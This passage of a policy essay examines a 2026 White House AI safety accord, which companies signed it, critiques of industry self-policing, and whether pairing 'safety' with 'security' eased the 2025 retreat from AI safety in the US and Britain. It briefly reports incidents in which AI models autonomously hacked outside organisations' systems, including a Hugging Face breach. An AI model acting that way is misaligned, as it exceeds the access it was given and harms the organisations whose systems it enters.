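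The word "trust" survived, but companies are now to earn it through controls and audits, which the accord's text presents as a source of "confidence" for customers and the public. In 2023 they were to earn it partly by labelling content and reporting on their models. Huang told reporters that "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). That is reasonable for a model that might break into a bank's computer systems, but an image generator can be safe and still leave people unable to tell which pictures are real.

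The 2026 commitments do not cancel those of 2023, which had no expiry date. Companies that signed both have made two sets of promises, and the White House has attached dates only to the 2026 set.

### Who did not sign

Five of the sixteen companies that made the 2023 commitments signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The eleven that did not sign are Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Microsoft, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Musk's company is the only signatory that did not make the 2023 commitments.

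Some of the absent companies do not build frontier models, so the accord has limited relevance to them. The absences of Amazon and Microsoft are more important because both were among the first seven signatories in 2023, develop models, and rent computing power to other AI companies. Apart from these two absences, the accord's narrower membership suits its subject better than the 2023 list did. Musk's signature also fills a gap that critics noticed in 2023.

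### Self-policing and its critics

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He argued that outsiders would struggle to inspect AI models because "they're very complex", and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen from developers. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump expected the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misused the technology. David Sacks, his AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

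The administration could also argue that voluntary commitments are faster than legislation, much as supporters of "soft law" had in 2023. Six companies could agree on a page of commitments while Congress was stuck. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was still hard to reach. The companies had also disclosed several of the summer's incidents themselves, which is some evidence that self-policing can work.

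Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Duball noted that the White House had announced no way to enforce the commitments, and The News International found no clear consequences for a company that fails to comply. A company that misses the December deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but the accord sets no fine and names no official to impose one.

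Critics gained an example on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's internal team and board committee might help in such a case by giving a worried employee another way to report findings to the directors, but only if the directors were willing to overrule the executives.

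Trump's argument from complexity is the weakest part of his case, because the accord depends on outsiders being able to assess these systems. An auditor who can assess them for a board could presumably do so for a regulator. The stronger argument is that nobody yet knows which rules would work, so companies should try out controls before Congress writes them into law. Amodei called the accord "a start", and Zuckerberg said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. But in 2023 the White House described its commitments as a first step towards binding obligations. The accord says only that legislation may make sense, and Duball reported that Trump still opposed legislation.

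Trump said he was also considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.

Existing law may supply some of the missing penalties. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, in which the plaintiffs argue that the company is not excused because its models acted autonomously. Anthropic warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The FTC could also treat a broken promise as deception, as Kelley Drye had argued about the 2023 commitments, and a dated promise to hire an auditor is easier to test than most of the 2023 promises. Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors. The FTC's chairman helps lead the task force that negotiated the deadlines, so he is well placed to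 know if a company misses one. To enforce them, however, he would have to act against companies whose self-policing the president has praised.

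## Did the packaging make it easy to drop safety and keep security?

The packaging probably made it only a little easier to drop safety and keep security. In early 2025 the Trump administration turned against the word "safety" while promising to protect American AI from theft and misuse, as one would expect if the 2023 formula had made the two easy to separate. But Trump revoked the whole 2023 order, including its security provisions, and Britain changed its vocabulary in much the same way, though it had not organised its policy around the formula. Officials also gave other reasons for the change, mainly that they disliked regulation and suspected that "AI safety" meant policing speech and bias.

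### The argument

None of the main commentators on the 2025 change made this argument in full, so it is an interpretation of events and not an established position. It has four steps:

1. The White House listed safety and security as separate goods.
2. It defined neither word, so nobody could say exactly what a government would give up by dropping one.
3. It already justified much of its safety testing by national security.
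4. A later government could therefore delete "safety" and continue the work it liked under "security".

The fourth step shows only that officials could drop safety and keep security. To show that the wording mattered, one would have to argue that they kept less safety work, or suffered less political damage for cutting it, than they would have if Biden had used a single term such as NIST's "trustworthy".

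Zhao comes closest to offering a theory, arguing from research by Bowker and Star that once a classification enters an organisation's workflows, it shapes what people there notice, ignore and record. Zhao's opening example is Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. For the theory to apply in Washington, officials would have had to build the three words into forms, budgets or job descriptions. They had less than fifteen months before Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, and the order used the full formula only in its instructions to NIST.

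Experts told Axios in February 2025 that treating AI safety mainly as a security issue could be risky, because a narrow definition might leave out bias in automated decisions. They did not trace this new framing to Biden's wording. Kraus, who gave one of the fullest explanations of the retreat from AI safety, did not mention the wording as a cause either.

### Testing the steps

The July 2023 commitments had separate headings for safety and security. In the October order, the White House made "safe and secure" a single principle and put the work under one heading. It used the same pair for infrastructure guidelines and for the principles it wanted to promote abroad. An official could not have kept only the security half of the order by deleting a heading. The July commitments were much easier to split, yet Trump left them alone.

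The second step is also true, but definitions might not have helped. NIST had defined both words in its January 2023 framework, and the changes the White House recommended in 2025 did not affect the definition of safety. Officials were objecting to particular subjects, such as diversity and climate change, which they could identify without distinguishing safety from security.

The evidence for the third step is fairly good. The White House had called red-teaming "security testing" from the start, and two of the four subjects on which the order initially required companies to report test results were biological weapons and exploitable software flaws. But Biden also had a legal reason to present testing this way. He based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, so he had to connect it to "the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure". Without a new law, presidents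 can do much more for national defence than about the safety of ordinary software. An order with a different title would probably have relied on the same statute and justification.

The conclusion is partly right. CAISI kept testing whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks after "safety" was removed from its name. But the government also ended or stalled measures that were clearly about security, including reports on how companies protected model weights and compulsory screening of DNA orders. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, had gutted the government's security teams before Trump asked for new tests of frontier models.

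The renaming of the American institute also fits poorly with the idea that "safety" was dropped and "security" kept. Its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, contains neither word. Some politicians were willing to give up "safety" before Trump returned, and they did not replace it with "security". Axios reported in February 2025 that lawmakers from both parties had previously backed a bill to rename the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Representative Jay Obernolte planned to reintroduce the bill.

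### What Vance said in Paris

Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest public account of the new attitude on 11 February 2025, three weeks after the revocation. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) has the transcript. Vance began by telling the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not "to talk about AI safety", the title of the first such meeting, in Britain in 2023. Later he said that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

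One of his two main complaints about safety rules was that they might protect big companies from competition. He said the people demanding the strictest regulation were very often those who already led the market, so governments should ask whether a proposed safety rule would benefit the public or the company asking for it.

Vance's other complaint was about speech. He accused governments, businesses and nonprofits of using AI to advance social agendas, and mentioned image generators that had shown George Washington as black. He agreed that the internet should be safe, but said stopping a predator from reaching a child was quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion the government considered misinformation.

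Vance was much more favourable to security. He said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. The administration would "safeguard American AI and chip technologies from theft and misuse" and keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. Near the end he added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters".

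The speech therefore contains the split that the argument describes. Vance played down safety in general but still supported fighting theft, which had been a security promise in 2023, and misuse, which had been a large part of safety testing. But his complaints do not depend on how Biden had arranged the words, and he did not mention the formula or the 2023 order. The "safety" he dismissed was in the title of a summit, without "secure" or "trustworthy" beside it. By 2025 the word also appeared without the other two in the names of several government institutes, and many people called a whole field "AI safety". These uses probably made the word a more obvious target than its place in a list of three did.

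In CyberScoop's *In Paris, U.S. signals shift from AI safety to deregulation* (2025), Amit Elazari, chief executive of the policy firm OpenPolicy, described a similar change of priorities, with less focus on safety and governance and more on national competitiveness and national security. She expected cybersecurity to keep a role where it served that aim, for example by preventing large thefts of intellectual property. If she was right, security was also a means to an end, and the administration could drop a security measure it thought would slow American companies down. This explains the end of the reports on model weights better than a simple preference for security does.

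Others told CyberScoop that deregulation might weaken existing protections against misuse by hostile people. A former senior Commerce Department official told Axios that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might do little harm in the short term, but that the government would be in danger later if it could see less of what the most powerful models could do. At the time, it was not clear whether officials were targeting the institute's staff because of what they worked on or because new employees were the easiest to dismiss.

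### Other explanations for the change of vocabulary

The change of president is the simplest explanation for the timing. In *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump described the policies he was revoking as barriers to innovation and objected to ideological bias in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, similarly reported that the administration argued Biden's order burdened American companies excessively or reflected a social agenda.

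Supporters saw it that way too. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* described the revocation and the Paris speech as parts of one rapid correction to a "fear-based" policy. A government that rejects its predecessor's whole approach doesn't need to sort the measures into "safe," "secure" and "trustworthy" before cancelling them, and Trump cancelled them without doing so.

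However, a new president in Washington cannot explain changes that began earlier in other countries. Kraus gives the example of France, which joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Eighteen months before, France had itself proposed extending the Act to such models. In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and investors had put 105 million euros into the French start-up Mistral.

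Competition with China could have led the government to talk less about safety and more about security even if Biden had never used the formula. A government competing with a rival has reason to avoid rules that slow its own companies and to stop the rival from stealing their work. The pressure grew in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Nvidia's shares suffered record losses, and an influential Trump donor called the release "AI's Sputnik moment". But Biden had also tried to hold back Chinese AI, by expanding controls on chip exports, while still talking about safety, so the rivalry encouraged the change in vocabulary but did not make it inevitable.

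Industry pushed in the same direction. Richards (2025), a policy director at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. In Europe, Mistral's co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister, had warned that the cost of complying with the AI Act "could kill Mistral".

Companies did not all want the same thing, though. Vance himself presented safety regulation as something big companies were asking for. According to The Washington Times (2026), press accounts before Trump signed his June 2026 executive order linked Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to opposition to the draft, while OpenAI reportedly supported it. CSIS, a Washington think tank, interpreted the cut in early government access from 90 days to 30 as a likely compromise between officials worried about security and others more sympathetic to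 the industry (*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*). Such lobbying affects how much a government demands of companies more than whether officials call the result safety or security.

The association of safety with speech and bias best explains why "safety" was the word that fell out of favour. According to Kraus, some Republicans believe that people who talk about "AI safety" often mean left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, complained that an AI policy nonprofit was pushing "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with what he called censorship on race and gender under Biden. Kraus accepts that the term sometimes covers misinformation, diversity and climate change. He suspects the administration may therefore distrust any discussion of AI risk, even if only a small part of it concerns those subjects.

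On this account, the packaging hurt safety mainly by joining it to bias, and much less by separating it from security. In July 2023 the White House had listed bias and discrimination among the subjects of safety testing, so critics could find a subject they disliked under the safety heading. The October order is a reason not to rely too heavily on this account either. Biden moved most of the work on bias to a section on civil rights, but the section on safety and security was still revoked with the rest of the order.

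### Britain and the European Union

If separate labels made safety easy to drop, it should have survived better where officials had tied it to security. The main cases do not follow that pattern:

| Document or body | How it used the two words | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US company commitments, July 2023 | Separate headings | Never revoked |
| Section 4 of the 2023 order | One joint heading | Revoked in January 2025 |
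| Homeland Security's AI advisory board | Both words in its name | Abolished in March 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | "Safety" alone in its name | Renamed in June 2025 with neither word |
| UK AI Safety Institute | "Safety" alone in its name | Renamed in February 2025 with "Security" |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | One joint chapter | Both words kept |

Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in much more than wording. But the only document with separate headings for safety and security survived, while two of the three joint labels did not.

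Britain made the most literal swap, replacing "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech. The institute's 2023 founding document had divided its tests into dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, "system safety and security" and loss of control. It paired safety and security within one of these four subjects, but did not sort the institute's work into safety, security and trust.

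The UK government said little had changed. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In his statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had.

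That was not quite true of bias. Kraus points out that the institute had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, and he regards the 2025 announcement as a retreat from that pledge. In his letter to Parliament, Kyle replied in effect that other parts of his department were handling the subject, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme. He also thought the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the new direction for a different reason. It described the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security, despite its weaknesses.

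British officials used "security" very broadly. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, whose subjects included fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It also continued to cover possible dangers from the models themselves. In the American documents of July 2023, these subjects would have been spread across all three headings.

Britain's experience shows that a government could replace "safety" with "security" without first adopting the American formula, but not that the formula had no effect in the United States. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because British ministers may have been responding to Washington. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* cited a Politico report that the institute's website had changed its language in ways that matched themes in Vance's speech.

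Seth and Sankarapu (2026) take a different view in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They briefly discuss the British and American renamings together with the titles of the international summits, which went from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. They state that each change had "an independent cause" but do not say what the causes were. Vance's speech and Kyle's announcement were three days apart, so complete independence is hard to believe.

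The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a single "Safety and Security" chapter, with separate commitments for each. When Musk's xAI agreed to only part of the code in July 2025, it signed this chapter but not the ones on transparency and copyright. This is some evidence that layout matters, since a company choosing by chapter had to accept safety and security together.

But the code is backed by the AI Act, which imposes duties on developers whether or not they sign the code. Biden's order had almost the same joint heading but no such law behind it, so a president could end it with a signature. This legal difference explains the different outcomes much better than the wording does. The joint chapter also didn't reflect general European resistance to the new mood. In the week of Vance's speech, the EU said it would drop proposed rules that would have made it easier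 for consumers to sue over harm from AI. Its digital policy chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the aim was to cut red tape and denied giving in to Vance.

### Did the pairing protect safety work instead?

One could also argue the opposite, that placing safety next to security gave safety advocates a case they could make to a government that cared mainly about security. Some were already making it in February 2025, when Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund told Tech Brew that chip export controls and support for American chip factories would promote "AI safety and security" while fitting the administration's commitment to innovation. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute mentioned a "strategic advantage over China" alongside preventing catastrophic risks.

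The survival of government testing supports this claim, as does Britain's decision to keep studying dangers from the models themselves. But the formula had little to do with this. Even if Biden had never put the words together, advocates could have pointed out that a model that helps someone attack a power grid threatens national security. The two words also gave no protection by themselves, as the closure of the Homeland Security board showed. And the security argument does not help with less dramatic harms, such as a medical chatbot that gives the wrong dose.

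Reactions to the June 2026 order show how far safety work could continue under another name. The Washington Times said the order was full of language about cybersecurity and national defence "rather than AI safety or oversight". According to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), it was already clear that safety was not the centrepiece. Ars Technica still called the tests in the order "safety testing".

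In *Rapid Reaction*, a collection of comments from the Institute for Security and Technology, Philip Reiner welcomed the administration's acceptance of "practical safety checks". He called Trump's order the first American step in a while to make AI "more trustworthy and secure", wording close to Biden's phrase. Susarla, of Michigan State University, considered it a first step towards acknowledging some of AI's safety risks for national security. These reactions support the idea that a security justification can preserve some safety work. They are weaker evidence about the formula, because Trump issued his order more than a year after revoking Biden's.

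By late 2026 the administration was using the word "safety" again. The September accord made companies responsible for developing AI "safely", and the December deadlines included internal teams to monitor "model safety". If the 2023 wording had made safety easy to discard, the effect lasted about twenty months. The word came back because of a series of incidents in which models entered other organisations' computer systems, which would have alarmed officials whatever vocabulary they used.

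This slightly supports the opposite claim. The incidents were both safety failures and security breaches, and that overlap helped return safety to the agenda. But by then officials were explicitly asking for safety and no longer needed to present it as security.

The new safety commitments cover models that behave in unintended ways, but not bias. This fits the explanation based on speech and bias, since officials may have found the word "safety" easier to accept once it no longer covered those subjects. But the incidents alone might have been enough for officials to accept it, and the timing is consistent with both explanations.

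### How strong is the case?

The evidence that the formula helped cause the 2025 change is weak and almost entirely circumstantial. Better evidence might exist in the review that Trump ordered in January 2025, which required three White House advisers to identify actions under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy. If they treated similar tests differently because one was labeled safety and the other security, the wording mattered. The order did not require them to publish their findings.

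Without such evidence, one can reasonably say only that loose wording made the change easier to present. Officials could stop talking about safety, continue testing for weapons and cyberattacks, and say they were keeping the important part. That advantage came mostly from the overlap between safety and security, which Biden's drafters did not create. The change of president explains the end of the order much better than the wording does, and hostility to rules on speech and bias better explains why the word "safety" was unpopular. The formula may have contributed to either, but it probably didn't change which measures survived.
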